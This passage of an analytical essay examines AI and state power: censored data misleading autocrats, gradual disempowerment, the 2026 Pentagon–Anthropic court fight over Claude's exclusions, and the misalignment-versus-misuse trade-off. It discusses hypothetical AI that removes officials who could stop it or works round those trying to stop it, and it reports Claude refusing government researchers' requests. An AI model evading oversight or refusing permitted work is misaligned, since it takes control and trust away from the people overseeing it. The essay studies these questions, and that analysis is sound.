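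"Spirals of Delusion", a Foreign Affairs article by Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, argues that an AI with no aims at all could mislead an autocrat if it learned from what frightened people say in public. Votes and open criticism tell a democratic government whether its policies are working. Autocrats have had to rely on informers, petitions and secret opinion surveys, so they would welcome a machine that could tell them what people think. But the machine may just repeat the regime's own fantasies. Farrell, Newman and Wallace call the result "an AI-fueled spiral of delusion", as quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization, Optimized*.

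Suppose 60 people in a town of 100 support the ruler, and each writes one post online saying so. Of the 40 who oppose him, 20 are too frightened to write anything. The other 20 write one critical post each, and the censors delete half of these. An AI that judges opinion from the remaining 70 posts, 10 of them critical, will report that about 14% of the town opposes the ruler, when the true figure is 40%. If he becomes more repressive and only ten opponents dare to write, with the censors still deleting half of their posts, the AI will report about 8%, and the repression will seem to have made him more popular.

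The state could correct some of this error by keeping copies of deleted posts and training the AI on them too. In the original example, the AI would then report that 25% of the town opposed him. But the state can't train the AI on what people were too frightened to write. A paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", in which more repression leaves less information in the training data, so the AI performs worse.

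This is a serious problem for a ruler who wants to know what people think, but less serious for one who only wants to know where they are. Cameras can identify people at a demonstration whatever they write online, and the study of Chinese prefectures suggests that facial recognition reduces unrest. An autocrat might therefore get better at breaking up protests while understanding less and less about why people are protesting.

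These arguments suggest several ways for a ruler to lose command, and most of them don't need an AI that wants anything:

| How the ruler loses command | Does the AI need an aim of its own? | What is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers delay or alter warnings | No | Disloyal people |
| A foreign supplier cuts off the AI | No | A decision abroad |
| The AI reports that the people are content | No | Censored or fearful data |
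| The AI accuses a loyal minister | No | An error or a badly chosen score |
| The AI keeps removing officials who could stop it | Usually | Nothing simpler, unless engineers or a supplier direct it |

An autocrat should probably worry first about the risks in the top four rows, because they could arise with today's software. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks that China may be dangerously overconfident about its ability to control the technology, according to GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?*.

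### What governments have handed over so far

Governments are giving AI a lot of work. Schneier and Nathan Sanders note that in April 2026 the Trump administration listed 3,611 active or planned uses across the US federal government, 70% more than the last list under Biden. But a list of uses can't show who makes the final decision, which is often unclear even when a government says it has put an AI in charge.

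In Albania, Prime Minister Edi Rama made an AI system called Diella responsible for public procurement. The argument for this is that a machine doesn't take bribes. Pogled.info's *Каракас, промптът и Конституцията*, a hostile opinion column, replies that someone still writes the database and sets the weights that determine which bidder wins. Discretion would move from procurement officials to programmers and system administrators, and a government whose friends won a contract could blame the software.

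That objection is sound, but it concerns what Diella might do, and the column doesn't name any contract that Diella awarded. To find out how much authority it has, one would need to know who chooses the criteria, whether officials must follow its ranking and who can overrule it. If Diella only ranks bids for an official to approve, the case is closer to that of the minister who signs whatever the system recommends.

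The same column describes a Japanese party called the Path to Rebirth. After it lost badly in an election, a 25-year-old doctoral student, Koki Okumura, took over and announced that an AI was the real leader and he was only its assistant. The AI can't have much to command after such a defeat. Okumura also presumably decides what to ask it and what to do with the answers, which gives him a good deal of power.

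Donald Trump reportedly consulted Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, about a much more important decision, though Grok had no formal authority. IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* (2026) summarises a TIME report that Trump spent hours questioning Grok during a meeting with Musk in December 2025. Among other things, he asked how Venezuelans would react if US forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly answered that many would celebrate. US forces captured Maduro the following month, and many Venezuelans did celebrate.

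*Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (The Korea Times, 2026) points out that there is no evidence the chatbot determined the operation. Trump may already have made up his mind. But the chatbot's answer could matter even if it only encouraged him, and the man sitting with him owned the company that supplied it.

On 28 October 2026 two senior Democrats in the House of Representatives, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to Trump, telling him to preserve all official exchanges with chatbots and asking for a private briefing by 11 November. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records* reports that they called the technology "highly manipulable and demonstrably error-prone" and asked whether suppliers could see or keep the White House's questions. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* says they also asked about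 past incidents that had raised concerns.

Raskin and Garcia were worried about errors and about people who might influence the answers. Neither worry depended on Grok having goals of its own. With their request, they were also trying to address a principal-agent problem, because a president is supposed to act for the public, but the public can't see what he asks a chatbot or what it tells him.

The White House said it preserves all the records the law requires. That may be less than Raskin and Garcia want. They rely on the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded was unconstitutional in April 2026, according to the House Democrats' Litigation Task Force.

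## Can people lose control of a state when nobody is seeking power?

A chain of automated rules could freeze an opposition party's bank accounts even if no official or AI agent meant to target the party. Writers on gradual disempowerment think citizens could lose control of a whole state in much the same way. If they are right, it is a mistake to ask only whether the danger comes from people's aims or an AI's.

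Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest statement of this view in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that AI could push people out of the economy, culture and the state "without any coordinated power-seeking".

### Why governments look after people

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for governments as well as software, to mean how far a system gives people what they want. They think governments stay aligned partly because people can vote and protest, and partly because governments depend on people to function. This dependence may matter more than voting, and it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a state without it.

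| What people supply | How it gives them influence | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | The state needs them to be productive, so it pays for schools and roads | AI companies' profits supply most of the revenue |
| Soldiers and police | They can refuse orders or let the government fall | Machines do the fighting and the watching |
| Officials and judges | They use their discretion when they apply the law | AI drafts and interprets laws that people can barely follow |

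States that needed educated workers and motivated armies had good reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues say this was true even of some autocracies. In South Korea and Taiwan, investment in education helped bring about democracy two generations later.

To illustrate the tax link with invented numbers, suppose a government is considering a crackdown that would make its people a fifth less productive by closing universities and driving skilled workers abroad. If taxes on people supply 90% of its revenue, the crackdown costs it 18% of its budget. If AI companies pay most of the tax and people supply only 10%, it costs 2%. This drop in cost doesn't require the ministers to become crueller or the AI to do anything except its work.

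Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely more and more on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and "what the law even is". Elections could continue, but people's choice of government would make less difference.

### What oil money does to a government

Some states already tax their people little. Political scientists call them rentier states, and the usual examples are the oil monarchies of the Gulf. According to the theory, rulers there can ignore taxpayers and buy support with subsidies and welfare. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Kulveit says that states which no longer need their citizens are "less likely to be democratic", and compares them to oil states.

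*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) tracks 36 countries before and after their oil production peaked. This is more informative than comparing countries like Saudi Arabia and Denmark, which differ in so much besides oil. Ten years after the peak, 33 of the 36 had become more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to other countries, and by about 20 points among the larger producers. This is fairly good evidence that a government's source of income affects how it treats people.

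However, these countries were losing a source of easy money, whereas AI would give one to countries that are already democracies. Norway was a settled democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Even in the Gulf, the theory is a poor guide to particular cases. The Carnegie Endowment (2008) reported that oil's share of Kuwait's government revenue rose from 88.7% to 93.2% in four years. Kuwait should have become more autocratic if the theory were right, but its politics did not fit that pattern.

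Rice University's *Mideast energy subsidy reforms succeed against the odds* (2019) describes another exception. Jim Krane, an energy researcher there, found that Middle Eastern governments had cut subsidies and raised taxes, although according to the theory they bought their people's support with cheap energy and low taxes. This counts against the theory. But if rulers can withdraw benefits and stay in power, people who expect to live on a share of the state's AI revenue can't count on the payments continuing.

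Oil also replaces much less than AI might. An oil state can do without income tax, but it still needs police officers, soldiers and clerks. Michael Ross's earlier article *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* tested three ways oil might harm democracy. Oil lets governments tax less and spend more, pays for security forces, and makes a country rich without moving people into the kinds of jobs that help them organise and demand a say. AI revenue could have all three effects, and with AI the security forces might not need recruits.

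### Competition between states

A government that foresaw this could decide to keep people in these jobs. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be viable because, like Hendrycks, they think a country that holds back could lose out to its rivals. They cite the conclusion, from research on competition between states, that "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not it is good for people.

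But states compete much less directly than companies. Customers can quickly switch brands, while countries have survived for decades with terrible bureaucracies. Competitive pressure is probably strongest in defence and much weaker in a benefits office or a family court. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face, told CBS News that organisations should build in "strategic friction", meaning fixed points where a person has to take part. In a benefits office, this might delay each claim by a few days, which no foreign enemy could exploit.

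Economic competition could still weaken such rules. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps unless many countries adopt them, because countries that limit AI will grow more slowly. Their argument is therefore stronger if countries are close rivals than if a few large powers can agree on what to keep under human control.

### Who would have the power instead?

In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who also studies AI-enabled coups, argues that gradual disempowerment is less of a separate danger than it seems, because the convincing scenarios either need misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people. He finds it hard to see how the heads of states and leading AI companies could lose power if their AI did what they wanted.

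Kulveit replied that the person nominally in charge of a large institution often serves it more than they control it. For example, Britain still collects taxes in the name of His Majesty. British monarchs once had a good deal of say over these taxes and could spend the money, but now they have almost no say over either the taxes or the spending.

The British monarchy shows that formal power can outlast real power, but it is a bad example of power fading when nobody is seeking it, because Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him. Later kings presumably remembered this when Parliament asked them for further concessions.

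One of Kulveit's co-authors gave a better answer. A leader might knowingly accept a bargain in which he is rich and powerful for a century and an AI then takes over his domain. Leaders who refuse could fall behind those who accept. This explains why people who understand the danger might go along with it. However, it also means that the leaders are seeking power. They want it now and don't much care who has it later, which is an ordinary political failing.

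Davidson also thinks people could stay rich by owning assets and having AI invest for them. Kulveit objected that property is only safe while the state protects it, and Davidson answered that this is already true. But losing that protection would hurt people more if nobody could earn a living. A worker whose savings disappear can earn more, while a pensioner who loses her pension may go hungry.

In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that his critics answer a problem in one part of society by relying on another part to fix it. They say that if people lose economic power, the state will redistribute wealth, and that if the state stops listening, culture and democratic institutions will restrain it. He thinks each reply is reasonable by itself, but that the state, the economy and culture would all be losing their need for people at the same time.

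Three weakening institutions may not be able to support one another. But they start out serving people fairly well, and Davidson asks why they wouldn't help one another stay that way. Whether they would depends on how strong each effect is, which nobody has measured. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking, among other things, the share of major company decisions that AI mostly makes and how complex legislation is becoming.

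The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that people in these scenarios put up so little resistance. He says that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the conflicts that would slow or reverse it. He borrows a metaphor from Alex Roland's book *War and Technology*, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Anyone who regards AI as a tool could make the same argument.

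This criticism isn't quite fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider protest. They argue that AI surveillance could stop protests before they had any effect, and that countries that hold back on AI may lose to those that don't. But Jedlička is right that a society fighting bitterly over AI would look very different from one that drifts. The timing of the fight also matters, because if Kulveit and colleagues are right, people have more leverage now than they will have later.

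### States as artificial people

Both sides of this argument say that "the state" wants or decides things. Thomas Hobbes took this way of speaking seriously in *Leviathan* (1651). He begins with machines that move by springs and wheels, like a watch, and then describes the state as "an artificial man", with sovereignty as its soul and officials as its joints. People build it to protect themselves, and it then acts in their name.

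In *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman argues that states and corporations are already artificial agents, which make decisions that no single person in them makes. They also outlive their members. Britain, for example, paid off the last of its First World War bonds in 2015, long after the ministers who issued them had died. The book's subtitle lists corporations, states and AIs together as things to which people have given control of their lives.

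A group can make a decision that most of its members reject. Suppose three ministers must decide whether to freeze a party's bank accounts. The law allows this only if some payments were suspicious and the party knew about them.

| | Were the payments suspicious? | Did the party know about them? | Should we freeze the accounts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minister B | Yes | No | No |
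| Minister C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The ministers freeze the accounts if they vote on the two legal questions and then apply the law, but not if they vote directly on whether to freeze them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The outcome depends on the voting procedure, which somebody else may have written years before.

This doesn't give the state a mind of its own. The ministers could notice the result and change the procedure. Hobbes himself held that a state can act only through the person or assembly that represents it.

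### When the user of the tool is an institution

Someone who uses a hammer knows what she wants, sees where the nail goes and can stop. A state's purposes are spread across laws, budgets and targets that different people wrote at different times, often with conflicting aims. Calling AI a tool of the state may therefore mean only that one artificial agent, the AI, serves another, the state, whether or not any living person wants the result.

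This makes it harder to say whom a government's AI should obey. Kulveit thinks there are two possibilities and likes neither. If the AI serves the institution, the people at the top may end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves a particular person, such as the president, a republic turns into a personal dictatorship.

Davidson doubts that leaders would let the first of these happen, because they could see it coming and change the AI's goals. He also asks why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people. But a state's official purposes can differ greatly from the ones its officials act on. The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed freedom of speech, and Stalin's government would soon have shut down or replaced an AI that took this literally.

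A defender of the tool view could answer that this is a problem with bureaucracy, which is much older than AI. That is true, and a good reason not to blame AI for every decision that nobody seems to have made. But Hobbes's artificial man, the state, has always been made up of people who could balk at what it was doing. If AI replaces them, the claim that AI does not seek power could remain true. The claim that the risk flows through political actors would also hold, but only if the state itself counts as one, which is much less reassuring than being able to name the minister responsible.

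### Technology that changes its user

A tool might also alter the government that uses it. The political theorist Langdon Winner made a general argument of this kind in his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", which describes two ways a technology can be political. First, people can use it to settle a dispute or favour a group. Winner's example is the low bridges on Long Island, which the planner Robert Moses supposedly chose to keep buses, and so poor and Black New Yorkers, away from the beaches, though historians have disputed this story. Second, some technologies require or strongly favour certain political arrangements. For example, Winner thought that a country with an atom bomb has to keep it under a strict chain of command.

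In *Artificial Intentions*, Keymolen and van der Haak (2026) think the second idea deserves more attention when governments use AI. They argue that AI's need for data, expertise and infrastructure requires new governance structures that cut across the usual hierarchy and draws governments into partnerships with private companies.

Suppose a ministry wants AI to find benefit fraud. It needs records from other departments in a form the software can read, specialists who understand the system, and computers, which it will probably have to rent. After five years it may share most of its data, employ fewer caseworkers and be unable to pay anyone without its supplier. The minister only wanted to find fraud, and may never have decided on any of these changes.

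The argument is about AI's effects and doesn't attribute agency to it. AI needs data centres as a railway needs stations, and neither need is an intention. A defender of the tool view can therefore accept nearly all of the argument, adding that the government chose to buy the system and could choose differently, for instance by running an open model itself. This reply works well where AI merely encourages a particular arrangement. It works less well where AI requires one, since even a state-owned system needs data and specialists. In that case, the defender has to give up the idea that using a tool leaves its user unchanged.

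### The fourth actor

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go further. They propose that governments should treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and businesses. The name comes from the proverbial 800-pound gorilla, which sits wherever it wants. They call the claim "functional, not ontological", and say that it doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious or has moral status. By their test, something is an actor if others:

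- have to organise their behaviour around what it does
- treat its outputs as decisions that need a response
- can't easily get round it or overrule it

One case is a British system for detecting benefit fraud, which wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate claims. Claimants had no meaningful way to contest the result, because staff were relying on the same opaque outputs.

But a traffic light also passes the test. Drivers plan around it, treat red as an order and can't overrule it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would reply that AI actors have further qualities: they combine information from many sources, have values built into them, are hard to understand and are hard to remove. These qualities exclude traffic lights, but they mostly concern AI's position in an institution, and we can't tell from an agent's position whether it has aims.

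Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also say that AI's legitimacy is "entirely derivative", because all its authority comes from the people and institutions that rely on it. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to grade school-leavers who couldn't sit their exams during the pandemic. It marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and after a public outcry the government used teachers' assessments instead. A defender of the tool view could cite the same case, since the government was able to drop the algorithm it had adopted. The benefits system is a better example for Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, because criticism forced the government to pause parts of it but the approach behind it stayed in place.

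callmemapo, in *AI, the Shadow Prince*, a blog post that presents the fourth-actor theory as its author's own research, compares AI to a minister whom the prince can't govern without. It says plainly that AI has no will to win and gains power only because people keep delegating to it. It also argues that calling AI a tool is like calling a corporation a tool of its shareholders, which is technically true but "ridiculous if you're trying to understand how power works".

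A corporation differs from a grading algorithm in having directors who meet, decide what it should pursue and change their plans when a regulator gets in the way. If ministers withdraw the algorithm, it doesn't look for another way to grade people. An AI agent that worked round the officials trying to stop it would be an actor in a much stronger sense. The theory groups the algorithm and the agent together, although a government can switch off the algorithm and may have to contain the agent.

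Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want checks and balances for AI like those that constitutions place on governments, such as review boards and emergency powers that expire automatically. These measures would be sensible whether AI is an actor or a tool. They concede that calling AI an actor does not settle who is accountable when it causes harm. A minister whose algorithm had misgraded thousands of students might use that label to shift blame to the AI, which can't be called before Parliament.

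## Should a government's AI be able to refuse orders?

Soldiers and officials sometimes refuse orders, and a ruler who replaced them with AI would no longer have to worry about that. One response is to build AI that can refuse too. But a commander in the middle of an operation needs to know that the AI will follow orders. In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, fought over this in court.

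### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for tasks such as analysing foreign intelligence and carrying out offensive cyber operations. They never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI could choose a target and fire without a person deciding.

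The Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. This history comes from Judge Rita Lin's August 2026 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also said AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

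Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over his department. He gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

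Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. The government normally reserves this label for firms tied to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

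Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, had written the memo that justified the designation. In it, he warned that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". On 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

Because Hegseth had used two laws, Anthropic challenged him in two courts. It won the first case on 27 August. Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had not given the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. The law in that case covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no sign that Anthropic would do so. She also noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security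 a few days before he called it a threat. But she accepted that the Pentagon could buy its AI from anyone it liked.

The government won the second case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 in its favour. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas applied a 2018 law on supply chain security. It covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation in order to disrupt or manipulate how it works. His argument went roughly like this:

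1. The law doesn't require a bad motive, because it applies to any person and not only to adversaries.
2. Anthropic deliberately trains Claude not to do certain things, so it manipulates how Claude works.
3. Claude has already refused tasks that government users gave it.
4. Anthropic and the Pentagon had recently disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, so the Pentagon couldn't be sure that Claude would work when needed.
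5. The Pentagon therefore had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk.

Katsas called the manipulation a "certainty", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). He said he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". What mattered under this law was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press story *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, on myMotherLode.

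The evidence for the third and fourth steps is rather thin. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. The agency was evidently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025. The researchers' questions may have looked like those of someone planning a biological attack. Judge Lin found that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem and that nothing suggested the agency was unhappy with the result.

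The disagreement about a military operation began with a comment an Anthropic executive made to a software supplier. Press reports identify the operation as the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January. The records in Judge Lin's case don't show whether the executive was worried about the ethics of the operation or about whether Claude could do the job. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

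Still, the Pentagon had reason to worry. A disease researcher can email the supplier and wait if a model refuses her request, but a pilot can't, and a refusal at the wrong moment could kill people even if the intentions behind it were good.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the law lists manipulation alongside sabotage and malicious functions, she thought Congress meant subversive or deceptive interference. Anthropic had told its customer what its product would not do. On her reading, a van maker that openly fits a speed limiter isn't sabotaging the van, even if the driver would like to go faster.

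Henderson's reading also avoids a practical problem. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If this training counts as manipulation, every supplier is a risk, and the Secretary can exclude whichever one he likes.

Anthropic made much the same argument on 13 October, when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition says the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) whether a logistics company would also become a supply chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without protection.

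On 18 November the government urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear Anthropic's case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by then, and the designation remained in force.

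### Who directs Claude?

Several people have some control over what Claude does in the Pentagon, and none of them has all of it.

| Means of control | Who has it | Its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Anthropic and the Pentagon | Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude Gov or enforce the terms through software |
| Training | Anthropic | Anthropic can't change a model after delivery, only supply a new one |
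| Testing | The Pentagon and its cloud providers | They can't try every situation |
| Instructions | Officials | Claude may refuse or make mistakes |

The government claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. It later dropped this claim, and Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no such access. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

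So officials direct Claude Gov from day to day, within whatever limits its training sets. The two exclusions that started the dispute were contract terms, so the two sides were arguing mainly about whether a company could refuse. An official who used Claude Gov for mass surveillance would have broken the contract, but Anthropic might never have found out. Whether Claude itself would refuse is a separate question, because deleting the exclusions wouldn't have changed its training.

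Anthropic trains Claude to follow a document called a constitution, which includes principles such as respect for privacy and political freedom. Claude has to apply these principles to situations that nobody at Anthropic thought about. If it refuses an order in such a situation, no official or Anthropic employee has made that decision. In this respect Claude resembles a civil servant whose upbringing shapes her actions, although her parents don't choose them.

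An AI that can refuse orders isn't strictly a tool, because it doesn't serve only its user's purposes. But refusing is different from seeking power. If Claude won't draft a letter, an official can write it herself, and Claude gains nothing. The difference is smaller in a ministry that has dismissed everyone else who could do the work, because an AI that refuses there has something like a veto, even if it isn't seeking power.

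A model may also fail in ways that nobody intended. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that it was still unpredictable. That is a good reason to be careful with Claude but a poor reason to prefer another supplier, because the government conceded in Judge Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Changing supplier would free the Pentagon from Anthropic's terms, but the new model would be unpredictable too.

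### Who should set the limits?

The government's best argument is that Amodei, unlike the president and Congress, was not elected. If a company can forbid a lawful military use of something the army depends on, it has a say in defence policy. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he thinks Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

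Michael says that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the exclusions. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, since the exclusions would otherwise have been absolute. But a general would understandably not want to have to call a company for permission during a missile attack.

The appeals court's majority took a similar view. Katsas described two frightening possibilities: an AI with too many constraints could shut down during an operation, and one without constraints could hallucinate targets. He concluded that the president and the Secretary of War must decide how to balance these risks.

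This is a strong argument for letting the Pentagon buy from another supplier. Anthropic never disputed that the Pentagon could do so, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the move. The argument is weaker as a reason to tell other contractors not to use Claude in their defence work. It also treats democratic control as control by the president, although Congress and the courts are part of a democracy too.

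Anthropic's argument is partly about expertise. A manufacturer often knows best how its product fails, and Amodei presented the exclusions as a judgement about Claude's reliability, not as an attempt to second-guess military operations. Anthropic also argues that the law has gaps. If the law allows an agency to buy location data from phone apps, this may do little harm when an analyst only has time to study ten people, but much more when an AI can follow everyone in the country. Tracking everyone could be lawful only because nobody thought it possible when Congress wrote the law.

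Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If he meant it, excluding those uses would have barred little that the Pentagon wanted to do. But its lawyers would normally decide first what "lawful" means, and they might define mass surveillance more narrowly than Anthropic does.

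Accounts of what Anthropic forbids also vary. According to Freedom Bunker, Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. But Judge Lin found that Anthropic had agreed to drop all its restrictions except the two exclusions, and RedState, which is sympathetic to the administration, says the company has allowed weapons development.

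A company's terms are also a fragile protection for the public. A new chief executive could drop them, and since its stock-market debut on 19 November, Anthropic has had public investors to satisfy. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, and other suppliers will have noticed.

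The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thinks Congress should set the limits, so that people's privacy doesn't depend on a negotiation between a company and the military. It still joined other groups in a brief supporting Anthropic in court, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Having Congress decide seems best. A statute would bind every supplier and every future president, and the people who wrote it would have to face voters. If Congress banned both practices, the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic's exclusions would mean nearly the same thing. However, Congress is slow, and a statute doesn't enforce itself. If a president ordered illegal surveillance, somebody would still have to refuse, or at least tell a court.

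### Misalignment or misuse

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many methods for making AI more obedient reduce the risk of misalignment but increase the risk of misuse. The paper is about future AI that surpasses people in virtually all cognitive abilities, though it suggests the same trade-off may exist in a milder form today.

A misaligned government AI may take power from people because power would help it achieve its own goals. If the AI is instead aligned with a particular group, that group can use it against everyone else. The AI gives no weight to what outsiders want, so there is no limit to how badly they may fare. An aligned AI would be more useful to a dictator than a misaligned one, which he couldn't rely on to carry out a plan with many steps.

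Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think this follows from the meaning of "alignment". In principle, an AI could be aligned with the interests of everyone whose welfare matters, leaving no outsiders to mistreat. Alignment also comes in degrees, and it can be static or dynamic. Suppose a president wants a fair election in March but wants to cancel it in October. A statically aligned AI keeps the goal he had in March, while a dynamically aligned one adopts his new goal. Dynamic alignment is therefore more open to misuse, but static alignment carries more risk of misalignment because people sometimes have good reasons to change their minds.

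Whether there is a trade-off in practice depends on the method:

| Method | How it reduces misalignment | How it could increase misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback: training rewards answers that people, or another AI, rate highly | Makes the AI more helpful and honest | Helpful, honest answers are also useful to somebody with bad aims |
| Representation engineering: developers adjust patterns inside the model that correspond to traits such as honesty | Can make the AI less inclined to deceive or seek power | Developers can make the same adjustments in reverse |
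| Corrigibility: people can correct the AI's goals | Allows them to fix a mistake | Allows whoever is in charge to give it any goal |

Developers also train models to be harmless, which makes them harder to misuse. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a small amount of further training can remove this harmlessness. They quote the developers of constitutional AI, in which an AI supplies the training feedback, who warned that the method could make it "easier to train pernicious systems". A government could also force a company's engineers to do the retraining, and then it would not matter how carefully they had trained the original model.

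The argument depends on who is giving the orders, which a simplified formula makes clearer. Let *o* be the chance that an AI obeys, *h* the chance of a catastrophe if it doesn't, and *b* the chance of one if it does, because somebody orders it to do something terrible:

Risk = (1 − *o*) × *h* + *o* × *b*

Suppose *h* is 20% and the government is fairly decent, so *b* is only 2%. Raising obedience from 90% to 99% cuts the risk from 3.8% to about 2.2%. But if a would-be dictator is in charge and *b* is 30%, the same change raises the risk from 29% to 29.9%. These numbers are invented, but in general more obedience reduces the risk only if *b* is smaller than *h*. Developers can't know which case applies, because an election or a coup may change who is in charge after they have trained the model.

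Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some approaches could avoid the trade-off. One is robustness, which means making an AI behave reliably even in unfamiliar situations or when people try to trick it. Robustness would stop users from talking a model out of its principles, and it doesn't directly give anyone a new way to misuse the model. But if the model's goals were wrong to begin with, robustness would make them harder to correct.

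Other suggestions include AI that follows learned habits without planning, AI whose goals have a definite end, and AI aligned with a very inclusive group. An AI that can't plan would be safer but much less useful, so a government might not want it. Aligning AI with a very inclusive group is attractive, but somebody has to decide what everyone's interests require, and whoever controls the model can retrain it to serve a smaller group.

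They have more confidence in governance measures, such as slowing the race between developers, having outsiders assess a model before its release, and making companies liable for harm. An outside assessor can look for both hidden aims and ways to misuse the model during the same visit, and finding one doesn't make the other worse. Publishing a model for anyone to download is an exception, because it spreads power more widely but also lets anyone remove the safeguards.

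They admit that this is speculative and that they examined only a few methods. Their argument is still useful to a government buying AI today, because a supplier who promises "alignment" may mean only that the AI will do what its operator says.

### Obedience, law or legitimacy

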